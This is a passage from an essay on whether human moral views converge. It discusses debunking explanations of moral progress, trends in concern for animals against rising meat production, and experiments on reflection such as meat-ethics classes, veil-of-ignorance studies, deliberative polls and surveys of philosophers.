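In Huemer's account, people learn moral truths in small steps. In each generation, a few people who are slightly less biased than the rest notice an error whose correction is close to what their society already accepts. For example, the English philosopher John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people accepted that, later reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and more often hold influential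 positions, such as author or professor. But influential people can also spread mistakes, so their influence explains why a new view spreads but doesn't show that it is true.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Huemer says the trend affects virtually every country and finds it difficult to think of an issue on which attitudes have gone the other way. But Pakistanis' views on obedience did, and countries have moved apart on several of the questions most closely tied to individual freedom. In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson doubts that opinions vary less now than they did thousands of years ago, and says we have seen "change, not convergence." The premise is strongest on slavery, which every government now forbids, and weakest on sex and the family.

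### Explaining the trend without moral truth

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, explains the trend by self-interest and empathy. Most people dislike being abused by the powerful and resist when they can. Cofnas thinks early hunter-gatherers overthrew the dominant males who had bullied them, and that farming later brought back rulers, who now had armies. Since then people have pushed back slowly and with many defeats. Black Americans, women and colonized peoples fought for better treatment. As a society becomes less violent, its members grow less used to cruelty and sympathize more easily with strangers, which leads to further reforms.

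This explanation doesn't rely on coincidence, because the same two causes work on every issue. Neither cause depends on moral truth. People would resist being enslaved whether or not slavery was objectively wrong, and Cofnas thinks natural selection explains why people feel empathy. A realist could answer that people learn through empathy that others' suffering matters. The history of abolition would look the same whether or not the realist is right, so Cofnas concludes that convergence by itself supports neither realism nor anti-realism.

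Hanson thinks rising wealth explains changes in values better than moral learning does. Huemer objects to this kind of explanation because aristocrats were rich and secure, and they were the oppressors. But living in a rich society may affect people differently from being rich in a poor one. Hanson points out that people in rich societies have far fewer children than people in poor ones, even where rich people have about as many as their poorer neighbors. The survey evidence is a bigger problem for Hanson's explanation. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong, but their views on homosexuality moved further apart.

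A third explanation is pressure to conform. According to Cofnas, the philosopher Jeroen Hopster thinks that trade and shared information are drawing societies into one global culture, that its members adopt its values, and that this culture is now fairly liberal partly by accident. If less liberal countries had dominated the last two centuries, the same pressure might have spread their values instead. White and Muthukrishna's results on education fit this view. Conformity doesn't explain why liberal ideas first succeeded where they did, but Cofnas's account could.

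The reforms also helped one another, which makes the coincidence less surprising. People who had learned to argue that slaves were equal to their masters could use much the same argument for women. *Moral Teleology*, a book that explains moral progress through cultural evolution and rejects the realist account, adds that institutions can preserve reforms and build on them. Societies could then improve by their own standards over many generations without detecting independent moral truths.

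For someone who holds the preference view, how much of the trend came from reasoning matters more than whether there are moral truths. Singer thinks reasoning, such as applying an argument about slaves to women, drove much of the change. Giving in to a strike or copying a powerful neighbor would not count as reasoning. Smith's case for convergence relied partly on the past success of moral argument. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* objects that people may have come to agree for reasons unrelated to rational debate. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that fully rational people would agree about the remaining disputes.

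The same caution applies to the evidence of divergence. If religion and politics made Australian and Pakistani values diverge, Australians and Pakistanis might still agree if they reflected. A skeptic who dismisses the abolition of slavery as evidence because people didn't reason their way to it can't treat the survey results as evidence about reflection.

### Concern for animals and the number of animals farmed

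Animals can't vote, strike or rebel, so growing concern for them would be hard to explain by the self-interest of the oppressed. Cofnas accepts that people throughout the world have become more concerned about animal welfare. In a 2023 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of respondents across the European Union said farm animals in their country should have better protection. The European Union banned the barest kind of battery cage for hens in 2012, and in 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved a measure that banned the sale of eggs from caged hens.

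Meanwhile, people have been eating far more meat. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization publishes estimates that go back to 1961.

| | 1961 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.1 billion | 8.1 billion |
| Meat produced | About 70 million tonnes | More than 360 million tonnes |
| Meat per person | About 23 kg | About 45 kg |

Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Few people have stopped eating meat, even in countries where many say they care about animals. In Gallup polls, 6% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and 4% did in 2023.

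The concern may be sincere despite these figures. The population more than doubled, and much of the growth in consumption came in countries such as China, where people could afford meat regularly for the first time. The people who ate more were often not the ones who told pollsters they wanted better protection for animals. The number of animals killed also depends on which kind people eat. One cow provides as much meat as more than a hundred chickens, so a family that switches from beef to chicken for its health causes many more deaths without changing its mind about animals.

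But people in rich countries still eat a lot of meat, and those who support animal welfare often buy the cheapest product. Suppose Ben votes to ban cages for hens but keeps buying eggs from caged hens until the ban takes effect. He may think his own shopping makes almost no difference, while a law would change every farm. Or he may have voted for the ban because it cost him nothing at the time and made him feel kind. If he later voted to repeal it when eggs became expensive, that would suggest his concern was weak, though he might also have been short of money. On the preference view, neither his vote nor his shopping automatically shows what he values.

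## What happens when people are led to reflect

Researchers can isolate the effect of reflection on people's values by asking some people to think about a moral question and comparing them with similar people who don't. They have tried this with students, online volunteers and random samples of voters. They have also surveyed philosophers, who have reflected for years, though by choice rather than by assignment.

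### Students who study the ethics of eating meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment that divided 1,143 philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article in which James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other group did the same with an article by Singer about giving to charity. Singer and Cokelet expected the meat group to buy less meat afterward. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had found that ethics professors behave no better than their colleagues.

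Singer and Cokelet were right. The researchers had campus food receipts for 495 of the students. In both groups, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat before the class. Afterward the share fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In a questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

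The change was spread across many students but was small for most of them. Only one seemed to have become a vegetarian, and students' opinions about meat were only weakly related to what they bought (a correlation of −0.13). When the researchers gave everyone a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, only a third used it, and just 10% of the voucher users in each group bought a meatless meal.

After reading that people ought to give their money to the poor instead of spending it on luxuries, the charity group was *less* inclined to avoid luxuries than the meat group was. They may have resented the challenge, or they may have realized how much Singer was asking them to give up. Clara might react the same way if she thought about the suits and vacations she would have to do without.

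According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence had mattered most and rational argument least. Vegetarians had led all the meat discussions, and more than half the students in those discussions had started watching an optional video with footage of factory farms. So for *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer taught 730 more students, mostly with teaching assistants who ate meat, and showed the video in only about half the classes.

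The share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the video made no detectable difference to their opinions. Meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases among students who saw the video, and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't, though the second drop was barely statistically significant. Students whose teaching assistants ate meat cut down about as much as the others. This suggests that reading and discussion can lead students to buy less meat even without a vegetarian teacher or upsetting pictures.

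Students may have influenced each other even though they could pledge anonymously. Overall, 39% pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, but the share ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. In one class, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

The economists Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante ran a similar experiment, but their lesson was about climate change and health instead of animal suffering.

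| Experiment | Students with purchase records | Share of all purchases containing meat | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, 2017 | 495, about half of them a control group | 28% to 25% (control group 28% to 29%) | At least several weeks |
| Riverside, 2019 | 113, plus 226 for comparison | 30% to 23% (comparison group 31% to 30%) | About two months of records |
| Jalil and colleagues | 215, about half of them a control group | 58% to 54% (control group steady at about 66%) | Faded by the end of the school year |

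Such effects don't always fade. In a study that tracked more than 100,000 meals over three years, students who were given information about meat and climate change reduced their share of meals with meat by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal. Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues also tested short educational videos in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, but the first of their two experiments had only 39 participants.

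The Riverside experiments are the best evidence here that reasons can increase concern for animals. But the researchers chose this topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think people should eat less factory-farmed meat. They assigned no reading on the other side, though the assistants did present objections in class. The experiments show that students respond to a good case for one conclusion, but not what they would think after reading the best case for every conclusion.

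### A higher average without a narrower spread

People's average concern for animals can rise without their views becoming more alike. For example, if a class raises five people's average rating of how much a hen's suffering matters from 3 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, their individual ratings may or may not be closer together than before.

| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
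| Before the class | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| After, if everyone moves equally | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.4 |
| After, if those who cared least catch up | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.6 |
| After, if only those who cared most move | 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 | 4 | 2.6 |

People converge only if those who cared least catch up with the rest. The averages don't show whether this happened, and judged by them alone, the class would seem to have worked equally well in all three cases.

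The Riverside students were closest to the case in which everyone moves equally. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from −0.15 to 0.48, while the standard deviation barely changed, from 1.66 to 1.61. Their average answer on whether they would avoid such meat for the next month also rose, and the standard deviation of those answers grew slightly, from 1.95 to 2.01.

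The result is similar if we measure simple agreement. If a share *p* of people accept a claim and the rest don't, the chance that two people picked at random disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That chance was about 47% when 37% of the students thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, and about 50% when 54% thought so. So the class made students more concerned about animals on average and slightly more likely to disagree with one another.

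This needn't count against convergence. A group that moves from nearly everyone rejecting a claim to nearly everyone accepting it has to pass through an even split. If the share had kept rising to 90%, the chance of disagreement would have fallen to 18%. The results are equally consistent with a group moving towards consensus and one that will stay divided.

### Judging without knowing who you will be

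John Rawls suggested that fair principles for a society are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance," without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tried a small version of this in seven experiments with 6,261 people.

One experiment used a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Participants imagined they were equally likely to be any of the six, which gave them a five in six chance of surviving if someone pushed the man and a one in six chance otherwise. When they then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, they approved of pushing the man more often than people who hadn't done the exercise. In another experiment, people who had done a similar exercise were more likely to choose the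 more effective of two charities for a real donation.

These people might have been influenced by thinking about probabilities rather than by being impartial. To check, the researchers asked 735 people about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians only by killing its passenger. Some imagined they were equally likely to be any of the ten people, while others imagined they had a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but those with equal chances were more willing to save the nine.

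Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, applied the method to a shortage of ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic. A 65-year-old arrives at a hospital moments before a 25-year-old, there is one ventilator left, and whoever gets it will live to 80. Some participants first imagined a 50% chance of being either patient. The larger of two experiments, with 1,256 people, gave these shares who thought it acceptable to save the younger patient:

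| Age of participant | Without the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |
| Everyone | 53% | 61% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups almost disappeared. Only 37 of the older participants did the exercise and passed the comprehension questions, but the gap also shrank a lot when the researchers included everyone in the analysis. This is good evidence that self-interest causes some moral disagreement and that impartial thinking can remove that disagreement. Parfit expected this when he listed distorting influences.

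But the age groups converged much more than individuals did. After the exercise, every age group was split about 60 to 40. The chance that two randomly chosen participants disagreed fell only from about 50% to 47.5%, because people of the same age still disagreed with each other.

The exercise also didn't settle the moral question for everyone. Behind the veil, when people didn't know who they would be, 77% wanted the doctor to save the younger patient, but only 61% then called this morally acceptable. So at least 16% wanted the younger patient saved but didn't then call it morally acceptable. They may have thought the older patient had a right to the ventilator because he came first.

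Impartial people can also choose different principles. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximizing average welfare, while Rawls argued for giving priority to the worst off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes a study of 2,508 people who played a game about harvesting trees. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off player or maximize the group's total harvest. Those who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst off more often. They were also more likely to stand by their choice later, according to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*. In the hospital case, impartial reasoning favored the larger total instead.

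Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their results support consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. In *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, Paulo and Pölzler (2020) would count popular judgments behind the veil of ignorance as evidence for a moral view only if the veil is effective and robust. Bruno et al. (2023) found in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* that the veil's effect seems to depend on the order in which people receive information, which is some reason to doubt that it is robust.

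More "utilitarian" answers may not mean more concern for others, either. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several did not have more impartial views on matters such as giving to the poor. The donation experiment partly addresses this worry, because the exercise changed what people did for strangers. But the researchers measured judgments right after the exercise, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

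The veil experiments are evidence about agreement and about impartiality between humans, but hardly about concern for other sentient beings. In the dilemmas described here, participants imagined being pedestrians or patients, not animals. An experimenter could easily ask Ben to imagine an equal chance of being the farmer or any of a thousand caged hens. He would probably want bigger cages, but he might deny that his answer shows how he should treat hens.

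### Voters who deliberate

The American political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it were better informed. Researchers survey a random sample of people, then bring them together, usually for a weekend. Participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts. Then they answer the same survey questions.

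In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. On many of the most divisive proposals, the Democrats and Republicans who took part moved closer together than those in a control group. For example, Republicans' support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. A year later, the participants still voted differently from the control group.

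Parties can move closer together while individuals within them still disagree, as the age groups did in the ventilator experiment. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls, and found only a faint tendency for the spread of opinion within a group to shrink. In general, deliberation changed people's opinions much more reliably than it brought them together.

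Christian List, Fishkin and others found a subtler kind of agreement. Suppose a group is choosing between cages, barns and free-range farms for hens. Anna likes free-range farms best and Ben likes cages best, but both rank barns second, because they agree that the options lie on a line from less to more freedom for the hens. In several deliberative polls, more participants ranked the options along a shared line after deliberating, especially on issues that had received little public attention. This makes it easier to find a compromise, though people can still have opposite favorites.

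These polls are weak evidence about people's concern for sentient beings. Republicans may have changed their views on immigration out of wider sympathy, but they may just have learned that deportation would be expensive or hard to carry out.

### People who reflect for a living

If more reflection leads to more agreement, professional philosophers should agree more than most people. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed. Most worked in English-speaking countries. Respondents could accept more than one answer.

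| Question | Share who accepted or leaned toward each answer |
|---|---|
| Metaethics | Moral realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% |
| Normative theory | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% |
| Eating animals in ordinary circumstances | Meat and other animal products are permissible 48.0%, only the other products are 26.5%, neither is 18.4% |

The answers on normative theory bear directly on whether people's values agree. Neither consequentialism, nor deontology, which centers on duties, nor virtue ethics, which centers on good character, had majority support. The answers on realism don't bear directly on agreement, since a realist and an anti-realist can both want to ban cages.

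This disagreement changed little after another decade of thought. Some of the philosophers had also taken the survey in 2009. Among those who chose exactly one of the three theories, the chance that two picked at random disagreed was about 65% in 2009 and 66% in 2020, close to the maximum of 67% for three options. A majority agreed on some practical questions, with 82% accepting early abortion and 75% rejecting capital punishment. But that may partly reflect their politics, since 53% favored socialism and 30% capitalism.

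Philosophers seem unusually concerned about animals. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. According to Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, almost 60% of the ethicists said it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with just under 45% of the other philosophers and about 20% of the other professors. The three groups differed much less in how much meat they ate.

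A survey can't show whether studying ethics leads people to care about animals, as an optimist could say, or whether people who already care are more likely to study ethics. The ethicists were also more divided over whether eating meat is wrong than the professors outside philosophy were. By the same calculation as for the students, two ethicists had about a 48% chance of disagreeing, compared with about 32% for two professors from other departments.

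Philosophers' judgments can also depend on the order of the questions. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman studied this with pairs of dilemmas, such as the footbridge case and one in which someone can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. People who think about the footbridge first tend to be less willing to turn the trolley. In their experiments, published in 2012 and 2015, philosophers were no less prone to such effects than other academics. Specialists in the relevant questions did no better, and neither did people who had to pause and consider other versions of the case.

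Bourget and Chalmers found the same effect in their survey. Among philosophers who took a side, about 89% would turn the trolley if they answered that question first, compared with about 78% if they answered the footbridge question first. So even experts can reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they consider the cases. But when Bourget and Chalmers checked every pair of questions in the survey, they found only one other order effect clearly stronger than chance would explain, and it was between two apparently unrelated questions. The trolley cases may be unusually sensitive to order, and the effect may not last beyond the questionnaire.

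### From an afternoon to full reflection

Someone who expects convergence can fairly say that reasons influence what people do and think. A short article changed what students bought for weeks afterward, and a brief exercise made older people judge against their own interests. Both moved people toward concern for others. Since even brief reflection has some effect, much longer reflection might have a very large one.

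A skeptic can answer that most experiments found effects of only a few percentage points, that the participants were mostly Americans, and that the researchers chose the arguments. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American, "Easy come, easy go," about the first meat experiment. Her point was that people who change their minds after one class may change them back after another.

Different experiences might also make people's moral views diverge. In a 2025 study, *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, participants saw the results of choices between following a moral rule and doing what seemed to have the best consequences. They came to rely more on whichever approach had worked better for them. If Anna finds that breaking rules ends badly and Ben finds that it often helps, both could learn sensibly from experience and end up disagreeing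 more.

None of these studies comes close to the idealized reflection philosophers describe. A student at Riverside spent perhaps two hours on the argument about meat. A philosopher who thinks for 1,500 hours a year over a 40-year career spends 60,000 hours, or 30,000 times as long. Carlsmith's ten copies of one person, thinking for a thousand years at the same rate, would spend 15 million hours in total, 250 times as long as the philosopher.

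Lack of time isn't the only way these cases differ from ideal reflection. Firth's ideal observer simultaneously knows every relevant fact, vividly imagines everyone's experience and has no personal stake. The video gave students a slightly more vivid idea of factory farms, the veil reduced people's personal stake for a few minutes, and philosophers have had decades to think. Nobody has combined these conditions, and together they might have effects that none has separately.

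Philosophers' continuing disagreement is therefore only moderate evidence against convergence. They still don't know many facts, and academic journals give them a reason to disagree by rewarding new positions. But they have already heard most of the arguments that moved the students. If they disagree because they weigh intuitions and simple principles differently, more time to think may not lead them to agree.
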